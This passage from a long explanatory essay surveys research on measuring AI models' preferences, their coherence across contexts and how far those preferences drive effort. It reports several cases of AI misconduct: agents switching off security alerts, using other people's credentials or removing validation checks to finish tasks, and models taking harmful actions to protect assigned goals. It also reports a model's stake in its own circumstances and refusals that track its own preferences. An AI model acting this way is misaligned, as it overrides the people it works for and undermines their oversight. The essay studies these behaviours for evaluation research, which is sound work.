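|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The temperature result is what chance alone would give. Context also affected countries' rankings more than wording did. Rewording moved a country by 0.36 places on average, while changing the context moved it by 1.03 places on the questions of taste. These averages aren't perfectly comparable, because the rewording average includes the factual questions, where rankings hardly move.

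In a second test, Trhlik and colleagues compared each country's 20 ranks on a question in one context with its 20 ranks on the same question in another, and corrected for the large number of tests. On Llama 3.3 70B, 35.6% of the comparisons between contexts were significant, against 8.9% of those between wordings. They also report that 75.6% of country-and-question combinations changed in at least one comparison of contexts, against 34.4% for wordings. The first pair of figures is fairer, because each combination had ten chances to differ between contexts and only five to differ between wordings.

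Changing the context also changed the bias that Kerche and colleagues had reported. On questions of taste, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries of the Global North an average of 2.68 places higher than those of the Global South in the neutral version, but only 0.67 places higher in a vlog script. Rewording the prompts never changed this gap by more than 0.33. Compared with their averages, all five models leaned further towards the South in a vlog and further towards the North in the neutral version. An audit that uses only bare questions will therefore tend to find these models close to their strongest lean towards the North.

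When given the neutral version, which asks the bare question, the models reasoned in a formal, essay-like way and hedged more than in any other context. The neutral version should therefore be treated as another context rather than as a baseline, because its results may not be typical of the others.

Changing the writing task also changes the audience, the tone and sometimes whose voice the model uses. In the reworded prompts, for example, the school essay called for "examining both countries", while the Reddit post called for "making your case". The experiment shows that changing the task matters, but it can't separate the effects of these differences.

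### Lives, money and machines

The second experiment tested whether context changes a model's values as well as its preferences among countries. Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes based on those of Mazeika and colleagues, covering human lives, animals, money, AI power, the model's own survival and world events. For each context, they fitted a separate Thurstonian model to the choices and set the utility of "no change" to zero.

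Models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts. For example, they preferred a cure for Alzheimer's disease to a nuclear war whatever they were writing. The correlation between rankings in different contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean identical orders.

Finer differences were less stable. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome had ten chances to do so, one for each pair, and 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant. The average change in rank was 2.5 places out of 50.

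Outcomes about animals and human life moved the most, by around three places, and those about world events moved the least, by 1.4. Trhlik and colleagues take this to mean that context matters most where a choice has the least objective basis. Some of the pattern could be due to how close together the outcomes are in utility. Fourteen of them are nearly the same, each adding a year of healthy life or preventing one death in one of seven regions. Small changes in utility can reorder outcomes this close together, whereas it would take a huge change to rank a nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's.

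They also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose saving 100 dogs has a utility of 3 in a news article and receiving $100 has a utility of 1.5, so saving the dogs is worth two $100 payments. If the utilities in a Reddit post are 3 and 0.6, saving the dogs is worth five payments, and the exchange rate is 2.5 times as high. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

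These figures are less reliable than the ones for countries. Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates exaggerates the typical change between two contexts, which was a factor of 1.55. Some of this change would appear even if the model's values were fixed, because every estimate contains error. The controls for wording and temperature covered only the country questions, so nobody knows how much exchange rates would change between two wordings of the same task.

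The exchange rates also depend on the choice of zero, which here is "no change". Suppose the model dislikes "no change" by one more unit in a Reddit post but feels the same about dogs and money. Their utilities rise from 3 and 1.5 to 4 and 2.5, and the exchange rate falls from 2 to 1.6. A change in attitude to the status quo alone would therefore shift every exchange rate. This may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which strongly disfavoured the status quo in Reddit posts and had some of the most extreme shifts.

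Reasoning contributed to the instability. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its median shift in exchange rates fell from 2.33 to 1.36. (An appendix gives 2.47 instead of 2.33, but 2.47 is the average for all five models.) Contexts still made a difference without reasoning. In the country experiment, Llama 3.3 70B had more significant comparisons without reasoning (41 of 60) than with it (22), perhaps because its answers were less noisy.

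Noise also complicates the suggestion that more capable models are more sensitive to context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest number of significant comparisons in both experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest. Yet a change of context moved the 50 outcomes about as far in Llama (2.7 places) as in Claude (2.6). Claude's shifts were probably easier to detect because its choices were steadier. Exchange rates do support the suggestion, since they shifted more in Claude (a median of 3.68) than in Llama (1.69).

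Some of Claude's shifts could matter for safety. When writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions, it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one human death. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

### Who is asking, and for how long

A model's answers can also depend on who asks the question. Anthropic tested this on Claude Mythos Preview and described the test in the model's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests). The model chose between a small act of helpfulness, such as saving a user a few hours, and a change to its own circumstances that it had suggested earlier.

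| How the question was put | Chose the change to its own circumstances |
|---|---|
| Plainly | 59% |
| By someone introducing themselves as from Anthropic's model welfare team | 83% |
| With a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare | 91% |

(One passage of the card swaps the last two figures, but the order here matches its other statements and the results for other models.)

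Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and the model disagreed with its majority answer only 8% of the time. But adding a single note could raise the rate by 32 percentage points, so an evaluator who varied only the wording and option order would have mistaken the preference for a stable one.

Comparisons between models were more consistent. Claude Mythos Preview chose the change to its own circumstances more often than Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, however the question was asked. Evaluators may therefore be able to trust such a ranking even when they can't trust the percentages.

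Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, found that preferences changed less. He asked four recent models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. He varied whether the improvement had a drawback, who would choose, and whether the update was for the model itself or for another AI assistant. Of 384 comparisons, 26 showed a significant shift, and 16 of those came from changing who received the update. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, chose pride in 17.7% of its match-ups when the update was for itself and in 37.1% when it was for another assistant.

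The small number of shifts is only moderate evidence of stability. Each quality appeared in 31 pairs, so the test could have missed modest changes. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B also changed their choice in nearly half the pairs with a clear answer when Yazan swapped the options.

Evaluators can also test whether preferences survive a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely it is behaving like its usual assistant character. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to that character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when discussing a user's emotional problems or whether AI is self-aware. Internal activity isn't a preference, but this result is a good reason to offer a model the same choice both at the start of a new conversation and at the end of a long emotional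 one.

Asking the model to describe itself may not reveal such drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and filled in questionnaires in character. Their average answers barely changed between turn 6 and turn 18. Observers also rated how strongly the models expressed a high level of symptoms, and the standard deviation of those ratings rose from 2.49 to 3.87 over the same period.

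### When a different answer is the right one

A coherent system can give different answers in different contexts. A doctor who recommends surgery to one patient and rest to another isn't contradicting herself if their injuries differ. But this makes coherence hard to test, because an evaluator can nearly always find some difference between two tasks and call it a reason for the different answers.

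Factual questions are the easiest to judge, because a fact such as Switzerland's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether a model is writing a school essay or a Reddit post. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten comparisons between contexts. These shifts are inconsistencies, though they may involve only countries with similar life expectancies.

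Taste is harder to judge, because a writing task may require the model to speak for someone else. A vlog script is in the user's voice, so a model may pick the country it thinks a vlogger would like. A ghostwriter who praises Brazil for one client and Switzerland for another doesn't have contradictory tastes. Claude may have been writing in someone else's voice in Reddit posts, where it became more favourable to owing money and to an American housing crash. This looks more like an imitation of Reddit than a new view about debt.

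Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't tell changed preferences from the model's guesses about what the user expects, but they reply that preferences depend on context whatever the cause. That is enough for predicting behaviour, since readers of a biased news article get the same article either way, but it doesn't show that the model has contradictory values.

An evaluator can partly separate the two by repeating the test with a clearer prompt. The prompt could state that the choice will really take effect, that it should reflect what the model judges best, and that the article or essay will only report it. If the rates of 0.79 and 0.32 then move close together, the model was probably writing in character. If they stay apart, the difference is much harder to defend. The evaluator should also ask the model what the intended reader would choose, and check whether those guesses follow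 the same pattern as the model's choices.

The shift that Anthropic found has a similar pair of possible explanations. The model may have reconsidered its answer because of the note about training, which would not be incoherent, or it may have followed the note's hint about which answer the questioner wanted. An evaluator could test this with the opposite note, saying that training may lead models to overvalue their own welfare. A model that moves just as far in the other direction is probably following hints. Anthropic also asked which tasks were most helpful, and that ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking of tasks the model preferred. This difference is not a contradiction, because the two rankings answer different questions.

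A preference can also be too stable. *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models to have particular personality preferences, then prompted them to adopt the opposite personality. The trained preference persisted in 73.9% of 138 comparisons. That is reassuring if the preference is a safety rule that users shouldn't be able to remove, but it is a fault if the user was entitled to ask for a different manner. Every test should therefore include some changes that ought to alter the choice, because otherwise a system that chooses alphabetically will get the best score.

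### Deciding in advance what should matter

The axioms can't settle which changes are relevant, since they allow a buyer to value red balls more on Tuesdays. The evaluator has to decide, and should do so before seeing any results. A workable rule is that a change may alter the choice only if it alters one of these:

- what will happen if the system picks each option, or how likely it is
- what the system knows about those consequences
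- what someone with the authority to instruct the system has asked it to do

If a change does none of these, the system's choice should vary no more than it does when only the wording changes. If it does one of them, the evaluator should write down which way the choice ought to shift. A shift in the wrong direction then counts against the system, and so does a failure to shift when there is a strong reason to.

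| Change | Ruling before the test |
|---|---|
| A news article becomes a school essay, and the choice takes effect either way | No shift |
| The user asks what Reddit's readers would prefer | A shift is fine, because the question has changed |
| Twice as many people live near the worn valve | Shift towards repairing it |
| Someone from another department asks, with the same authority and the same facts | No shift |

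Deciding whether a difference between tasks is relevant sometimes requires a moral judgement. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Claude models showed regard for another AI model's welfare in 48% of cases when the other was also a Claude model, and in 36% when it came from a different company. An evaluator who thinks all these models' welfare counts equally would consider the maker's name irrelevant and the 12-point gap a bias. Someone who disagrees should have to explain why before the test. Reading the models' explanations would seldom have revealed the gap, because most didn't mention the other model's identity, at least in the reasoning summaries the researchers could see.

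By this rule, an agent should give a leak equal weight in the water company's two jobs, but a difference in budget might justify different choices. If the second station's budget is tighter, spending £20,000 on a valve could mean giving up something more important. The evaluator can rule out this explanation by offering the agent the same choice in both jobs, such as repairing the valve or resurfacing the car park for the same £20,000. If the agent then repairs the valve when planning maintenance but resurfaces the car park when cutting the budget, no relevant difference between the jobs justifies the change.

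## Testing whether preferences show in what a system does

Suppose the water company's agent picks the valve over the car park in both jobs, whatever the wording and order. Its answers are consistent across contexts, but nobody has observed it making repairs.

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may only summarise what it has learned to say, as its ranking of cities by population does. The ranking may have no effect on the model's actions, such as how carefully it checks a pump schedule. An evaluator can look for such an effect with three tests, each more demanding than the last.

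| Test | Example | What a pass would add |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The agent says that safety matters more than cost. Does it choose the repair at a particular station? | What it says predicts its choices in concrete cases |
| Choosing and doing | The agent picks one of two jobs and must then do it | Its preference affects what it does next |
| Incentive | The agent writes a report, and the best report wins money for the valve. Is it a better report than when the money would go to the car park? | It applies its abilities to getting what it prefers |

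### When words and choices disagree

In the usual agreement test, researchers ask a model which of two values matters more, then give it stories in which those values conflict. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 models, 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy, and 3,000 dilemmas. They ranked the values from the abstract answers and again from the dilemma choices, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They call the dilemma choices revealed preferences, but the choices have no real consequences, so by a stricter standard both sets of answers are stated preferences.

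The correlation depended heavily on which answers the models could give.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick a side | Must pick a side | Very different from model to model |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick a side | Much higher overall |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

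For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers only to the abstract questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between creativity and adaptability. If it has to choose between the second pair, its answer and its choice in a dilemma will both be arbitrary, so they may conflict, and the conflict will look like hypocrisy. Letting it answer "equal" removes that comparison from the ranking.

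The correlation fell to near zero when models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, because many of them nearly always did. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so few choices remained to compare. This result therefore doesn't show that a model's stated preferences conflict with its choices. An evaluator who reports a gap between the two should also report how many answers were neutral.

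Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. A few models improved, but many got worse, including all the Claude models. Either the stated ranking doesn't govern these choices, or a list of 16 values is too long for a model to apply.

Agreement is much stronger when the concrete question stays close to the abstract one. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of five unnamed models among 72 entities that could receive donations. The models compared every pair, then ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two methods agreed closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). As a check, the researchers also asked for an alphabetical list. The models ordered it almost perfectly, and the order was unrelated to their preferences, which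 suggests they had not been choosing alphabetically.

In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to give money to. The advice closely followed the models' own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across the five models. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Nobody told the models to act on their preferences, but the prompt for the paired choices described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

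All five models also refused more often when the question involved entities they liked less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three models explained 96% to 99% of their refusals about well-liked entities by calling the donation a personal decision. They gave that reason for only 51% to 61% of refusals about the least-liked quarter, where they appealed to neutrality more often. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the model might have answered a question about a different charity.

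"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, so a model may make the same judgement in answering both. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model has a goal for where the money goes. But users act on advice, so a preference that shapes the advice can affect where money goes even if the model makes no effort to promote it.

### Whether a system can say what drives its choices

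A model's choices can also follow a pattern that the model describes wrongly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They also posed similar choices between policies and between pieces of software. They tested four families of models, each with more and less reasoning.

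They fitted a weight for each attribute to a model's choices on 400 problems. The support that an attribute gives to drug A is its weight multiplied by the number of levels by which A is better. Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 1.5 for safety and 0.5 for durability. If A is two levels better on efficacy and one level better on safety, but two levels worse on durability, its support is

1.0 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.5

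The model should choose A about 92% of the time. Efficacy contributes 2.0, more than any other attribute, so it counts as the driver of this choice even though safety has a higher weight.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on 100 new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the calculated driver only 61.0% of the time. Some of these matches could be due to chance. At most three attributes can favour the chosen drug, so when the weights predicted the choice correctly, a model that named one of those attributes at random would be right at least a third of the time.

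Some mismatches are close calls. The attribute the model named differed from the calculated driver 42.0% of the time when the top two attributes contributed about equally, compared with 11.0% when the driver was clearest. But Freedman and Toni also tested 314 mismatches by removing one attribute at a time. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in only 36.0%.

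They call this "superficial belief", meaning that the models behave as if they had priorities but can only partly report them. A model's choices therefore aren't necessarily random when they don't match its explanation. The evaluator may learn more about the model's priorities from its choices than from its explanation.

### Inferring the costs behind a medical decision

Yamin and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, do this for medical diagnosis. They give a model a patient's details and ask how likely it is that the patient has a certain condition. Separately, they ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They need both answers because ruling out an illness could mean that the model gives it a low probability, or that the model puts little weight on missing it.

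Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalty for each action depends on the probability of illness.

| Probability of illness | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.50 | Diagnose |

The evaluator works backwards. If a model switches from ruling out to deferring at a probability of 12.5%, and from deferring to diagnosing at 50%, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm and deferring as half as bad. Real choices are noisier than this, so Yamin and colleagues assume that the model takes action a with probability

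P(a) = exp(−L(a)) / Σ exp(−L(a′))

where L(a) is the expected cost of the action and the sum covers all three actions. At a 30% probability of illness, the costs above give a 43% chance of deferring. Multiplying all of them by ten raises this to 88%. The size of the costs therefore reflects how steadily the model chooses, and only their ratios describe its priorities.

They applied the method to heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They also asked each model what costs it would use and counted how many of its decisions matched each set of costs.

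| Model | Costs it reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The reported costs matched the models' behaviour poorly. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because a program chose them to fit the same decisions. A model can also score highly on consistency just by always deferring, because that perfectly matches a cost function in which deferring is free. In some settings the models almost always deferred.

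Including the model's own probability estimate in the prompt made the model defer less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. This is odd if the estimate added no information, although a model may treat a number in the prompt as new evidence.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The inferred costs usually moved toward the target, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved away from it. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target most often, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move away from it. A hospital that writes its priorities into a prompt therefore can't assume the model will adopt them.

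The inferred costs also helped predict how much the instructions would improve decisions. Predictions that assumed each model would fully adopt the new costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement. Using the costs that the models appeared to adopt raised the correlation to 0.91, but those costs were inferred from the same decisions being predicted. When the prompt instead supplied accurate probabilities, it changed the models' apparent costs as well as their beliefs, and predictions that assumed fixed costs failed.

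### Making a system do what it chose

The models didn't have to act on those medical decisions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models from ten providers had to name one of two tasks on the first line of their reply and then start doing that task.

The aversion to tedium described earlier appeared in one experiment, in which models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.

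In another experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. Nine of the ten types of question came from Quora, and the researchers wrote the tenth to draw out the kind of text that models produce when told to write whatever they like. Nearly every model liked these "leisure" questions best. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that such a question would be chosen over an otherwise similar one with the baseline label only about 14% of the time.

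A third experiment used 180 work tasks from nine sectors. Professional and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest, though models agreed less about the work tasks than about questions.

More capable models had fewer preference cycles among the questions (a correlation of −0.67). Work tasks showed the same trend, but it largely disappeared when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias (the correlation shrank to −0.25). They prefer to include those models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair for predicting behaviour, but part of the trend may then come from weaker models choosing by position rather than from conflicting preferences.

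Unlike questionnaire answers, these choices determine what the model does next. An agent that picks its own jobs from a queue could leave the tedious ones until last. But the researchers didn't ask about the same pairs hypothetically, so we can't tell whether having to do the task changed the choice. They compare their design to experiments that pay people according to their choices, which gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Having to do the task gives a model a similar reason only if it matters to the model which task it does, which is part of what the researchers were trying to find out.

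Writing quality may also explain the preference for leisure. The models preferred well-written questions, and a language model helped write the leisure questions, while members of the public wrote the rest.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

A system may pick the job it prefers and then do it badly. The incentive test keeps the job the same and changes what success will bring. In the earlier tests of effort, the goal came from the prompt. Here the evaluator takes it from the system's fitted ranking and measures how hard the system works for it, which connects coherence to goal-directedness. The alphabetical chooser would fail because it has a ranking but makes no effort. The diligent contractor would also fail because it works equally hard whatever the prize.

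Slama and colleagues tried this with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. In the prompt, they told the model that the user was in a competition and would give one of the 72 entities the winnings from correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A | No clear relationship | Never refused |
| B | Higher for preferred entities | Never refused |
| C | Higher for preferred entities | More for less-preferred entities |
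| D | Lower for preferred entities, but short of the preset threshold | More for preferred entities |
| E | No clear relationship | No clear relationship |

Model D's lower accuracy did reach significance on a second, smaller set of questions. The effects were tiny. Model C answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its favourites, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern. Their results are correlations, so an entity's name could affect accuracy for a reason other than preference, such as being distracting.

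Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on harder tasks that required tools: 53 from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. Each model worked for its five favourite and five least-favourite entities, with five runs per task and entity. That makes 1,325 GAIA runs for each group of five. If a model succeeds 70% of the time and the runs are independent, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. This part of the study therefore couldn't detect a difference as small as Model C's, and Slama and colleagues acknowledge that it was underpowered.

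In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) designed a more sensitive test. They first fitted preference rankings for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The rankings covered political policies and whose lives to save, across different religions, species and nationalities. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the stated preferences were highly consistent.

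The models then entered writing competitions, where the tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In an example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiment, the model must write an essay in favour of bike lanes. If the essay wins, a sponsor will pay for work that saves 60 giant pandas. The same model also writes an essay for a prize from the bottom third of its ranking. Three other models judge which essay is better without being told the prizes.

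The judges compared 75 pairs for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four kinds of prize, or 8,400 pairs in total. They called more than half of these ties, leaving 3,865. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons with the same tasks and judges to check that quality could change at all.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred prize or less-preferred prize | 51.2% |
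| Told to make a maximum effort or not | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prize made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Telling models to try harder made a significant difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A rough way to compare the two effects is to divide their distances from 50%:

(51.2 − 50) / (76.8 − 50) = 0.04

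The preferred prize had about 4% of the effect of a direct request for effort. Even at the top of its confidence interval, 53.6%, it would have only 13% of that effect.

The models did no better work for prizes they ranked higher. Offering to save 1,000 people produced no better work than offering nothing. Letting the models reason first didn't help on the essays, the only task where Zhou and Ackerman tried it. The models could have done better, because asking for effort improved on their ordinary essays and reports, while offering a preferred prize did not.

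### An idle preference, or no way to act on it

A null result like this could mean that the preference is idle, affecting how the system answers questions about outcomes but not how much effort it makes. It could also mean that the test gave the system no way to act on the preference. The writing experiment is much better evidence for an idle preference than the null results on GAIA and Cybench, because it showed that the same models could write better when asked.

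*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that the researchers first asked models for maximum effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, and scores didn't improve. If a model already does its best on such tests, offering a prize it prefers can't raise its score. The same may be true of GAIA and Cybench, so an evaluator should first find a task on which effort can change the result.

The models may also not have believed in the prize, as a commenter suggests. The post's author replies that harmful prizes, offered in the same kind of prompt, did affect the writing, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, because developers train models to avoid helping with things like bioweapons, and that training could affect the work whenever such words appear, whether or not the model thinks the prize is real. The prompts also told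 the models to focus solely on the topic, which an obedient model might take as an instruction to ignore the prize.

Slama and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training a model to be helpful may make it work equally hard for every user and so override its preferences. In that case, the preferences could still affect behaviour when instructions are vague or the training is weaker. Alternatively, they say, the preferences may be shallow associations from training text, with little effect on behaviour. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they propose repeating the experiments on models with different amounts of helpfulness training.

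Some evidence suggests that preferences reduce effort more readily than they increase it. Harmful prizes made the writing worse, and Model C refused more often when a less-preferred entity stood to gain. In the writing experiment, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where the two prizes were furthest apart. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for preferred ones. This result comes from only one group out of ten, so it needs replication. Still, an evaluator who compares only attractive prizes could miss such an effect.

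The post goes too far in concluding that misaligned preferences found by questionnaire are probably not a safety concern. The models in the writing experiment valued people from some countries well above people from others. A model with that ranking might not write a better essay to save the people it favours, but if a charity asked it where to send aid, its advice might well follow the ranking, as the donation experiment suggests. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost, so the result may not hold for them.

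A fairer test would measure the same preference through several behaviours. The water company could tell its agent it has ten hours of inspection time to divide between the valve and the car park, then have it write up both inspections. The evaluator would record how the agent divides the hours and how carefully it checks each site. If the agent gives the valve eight hours but checks it no more carefully per hour than the car park, its preference affects how it allocates its time but not how hard it works.

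## Evaluating coherence and goal-directedness together

An agent that divides ten hours between the valve and the car park shows only one preference in one job. To score both coherence and goal-directedness, an evaluator needs several jobs that have different goals but the same side trade-off. The evaluator then measures how fully the agent uses its abilities on each goal and how much progress it will give up to protect something else.

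### One trade-off in three tasks

Suppose the water company gives an agent three tasks, each with a four-hour limit: checking pump records, finding savings in a budget and answering customer complaints. At the start of every task, a message warns that a disk holding a month of meter readings is about to fail. The company will lose the readings unless the agent copies them to another disk, but the agent can't do anything else while the copy runs.

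The evaluator starts each run in a fresh conversation and varies the copying time from one minute to three hours. The agent should make the copy less often as the delay d grows, and a simple curve describes this:

P(copy | d) = 1 / (1 + (d/T)ˢ)

Here T is the delay at which the agent makes the copy half the time, and s describes how sharply it switches. An agent that makes the copy on 80% of runs at 20 minutes and on 20% at 40 minutes has a T of about 28 minutes. T is an exchange rate, because it expresses the value of the readings in minutes of lost work. The spread across tasks is the largest T divided by the smallest.

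The goal-directedness score compares the agent's results with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities, as in the block tasks. The comparison has to allow for the time spent copying, or a cautious agent will seem to be making too little effort. Suppose an agent that fully used its abilities could answer 32 complaints in four hours, or 20 in the two and a half hours left after a 90-minute copy, and a random agent would answer none. An agent that makes the copy and answers 19 complaints then scores 19 / 20 = 0.95. It would score 19 / 32 = 0.59 if the comparison used the full four hours.

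The goals should also matter about equally to the agent. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. They first had the model compare pairs of goals, then pairs of harms, and used its choices to fit a score to each goal and harm. A weighted sum of the two scores explained over half of the variation in held-out conflicts. The model was more willing to do harm for more important goals. An agent may therefore accept a shorter delay in one task without contradicting itself, because it considers that task more important. Evaluators can run similar comparisons beforehand and choose goals that the agent ranks close together.

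The agent also has to notice the warning. Jaipersaud and Creager presented their conflicts in eight ways, from a one-word choice to a mailbox that the model had to search. The more it had to discover for itself, the less often it did harm, but mostly because runs ended without any decision. They therefore split the usual figure in two:

harm rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

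A harm rate of 20% could come from a model that decides on every run and chooses harm in 20% of them, or from one that decides on only a quarter of runs and chooses harm in 80% of those. Missed decisions lower the harm rate, but in the meter-reading test they have the opposite effect, because an agent that skims past the warning loses the readings and seems not to value them. The evaluator should put the warning in plain view when estimating T, and hide it in a log file in separate runs to test whether the agent looks for it.

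### Two invented models

Suppose two models produce these results.

| | Pump records | Budget | Complaints | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P: goal-directedness | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | – |
| Model P: delay accepted | 30 min | 3 min | 90 min | 30-fold |
| Model Q: goal-directedness | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
| Model Q: delay accepted | 28 min | 30 min | 33 min | 1.2-fold |

If the company gives Model P a fourth task, the evaluator can expect thorough work but can't predict much about how P will treat the meter readings. P would probably make a copy that takes two minutes and refuse one that takes two hours, since its choice at those lengths is the same in all three tasks. Between 3 and 90 minutes, its choice depends on the task. Model Q's choice is uncertain only for delays of about half an hour. Q will probably do much less than it could on the task, so someone should check its work,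 but the company can plan for how it will treat the disk.

In the budget task, P would lose a month of readings to save four minutes. Averages would hide this, because P accepts 41 minutes on average and Q accepts 30, which makes P look more protective of the data.

For comparison, Trhlik and colleagues found a median spread of 2.47-fold across five contexts. By that standard, P's spread would be extremely large and Q's would be unusually small.

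P may still be easier to fix. The company could tell it to make any copy that takes less than half an hour, and a model that works so hard toward its assigned goals might follow that rule too. The evaluator would have to rerun the test to be sure, because some of the models that Yamin and colleagues instructed departed from the priorities in the prompt. Q's carelessness could be harder to fix, since encouragement only partly closed the gap when Everitt and colleagues tried it on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

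### What each combination makes likely

| Goal-directedness | Coherence across tasks | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Persistent pursuit of a wrong aim, if the priorities are bad | Erratic accidents |
| High | Low | Thorough work that ignores a side constraint in some tasks | One aim pursued across many tasks |
| Low | High | Missed checks and unfinished work, with predictable priorities | Determined efforts to get round a safeguard |
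| Low | Low | Accidents that differ from task to task | Sustained pursuit of anything |

Agents that persistently pursue a task can treat a side constraint as an obstacle. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's safety testing, describes an agent that switched off security alerts after interpreting a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. OpenAI's audits also found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task or removed validation checks that were blocking progress. These examples don't show how common the failure is.

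A coherent agent can also neglect a constraint. Suppose a third model, R, never accepts a minute of delay in any task. Its priorities are perfectly consistent, and it will always lose the readings. *ManagerBench* (2025) found something similar. Given a choice between a harmful action that achieved a business objective and a safe one that achieved less, many models consistently chose the harmful action. The benchmark also includes a control set in which only objects are harmed, which helps separate models that avoid harming people in particular from those that avoid anything described as harmful.

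Low goal-directedness reduces risks that require persistence more than those that don't. An agent that gives up easily is unlikely to spend days looking for a way past a safeguard, but if it has a consistent disregard for data, it could still delete the meter readings with one command. A low score on the assigned goals also doesn't rule out that the agent strongly pursues some other goal.

When both scores are low, even good average results may not be reassuring. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that engineers in safety-critical fields treat variance itself as a liability. Flight software has to respond the same way each time because an acceptable average does not protect the passengers on a flight where it fails.

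### Why coherence can help or harm

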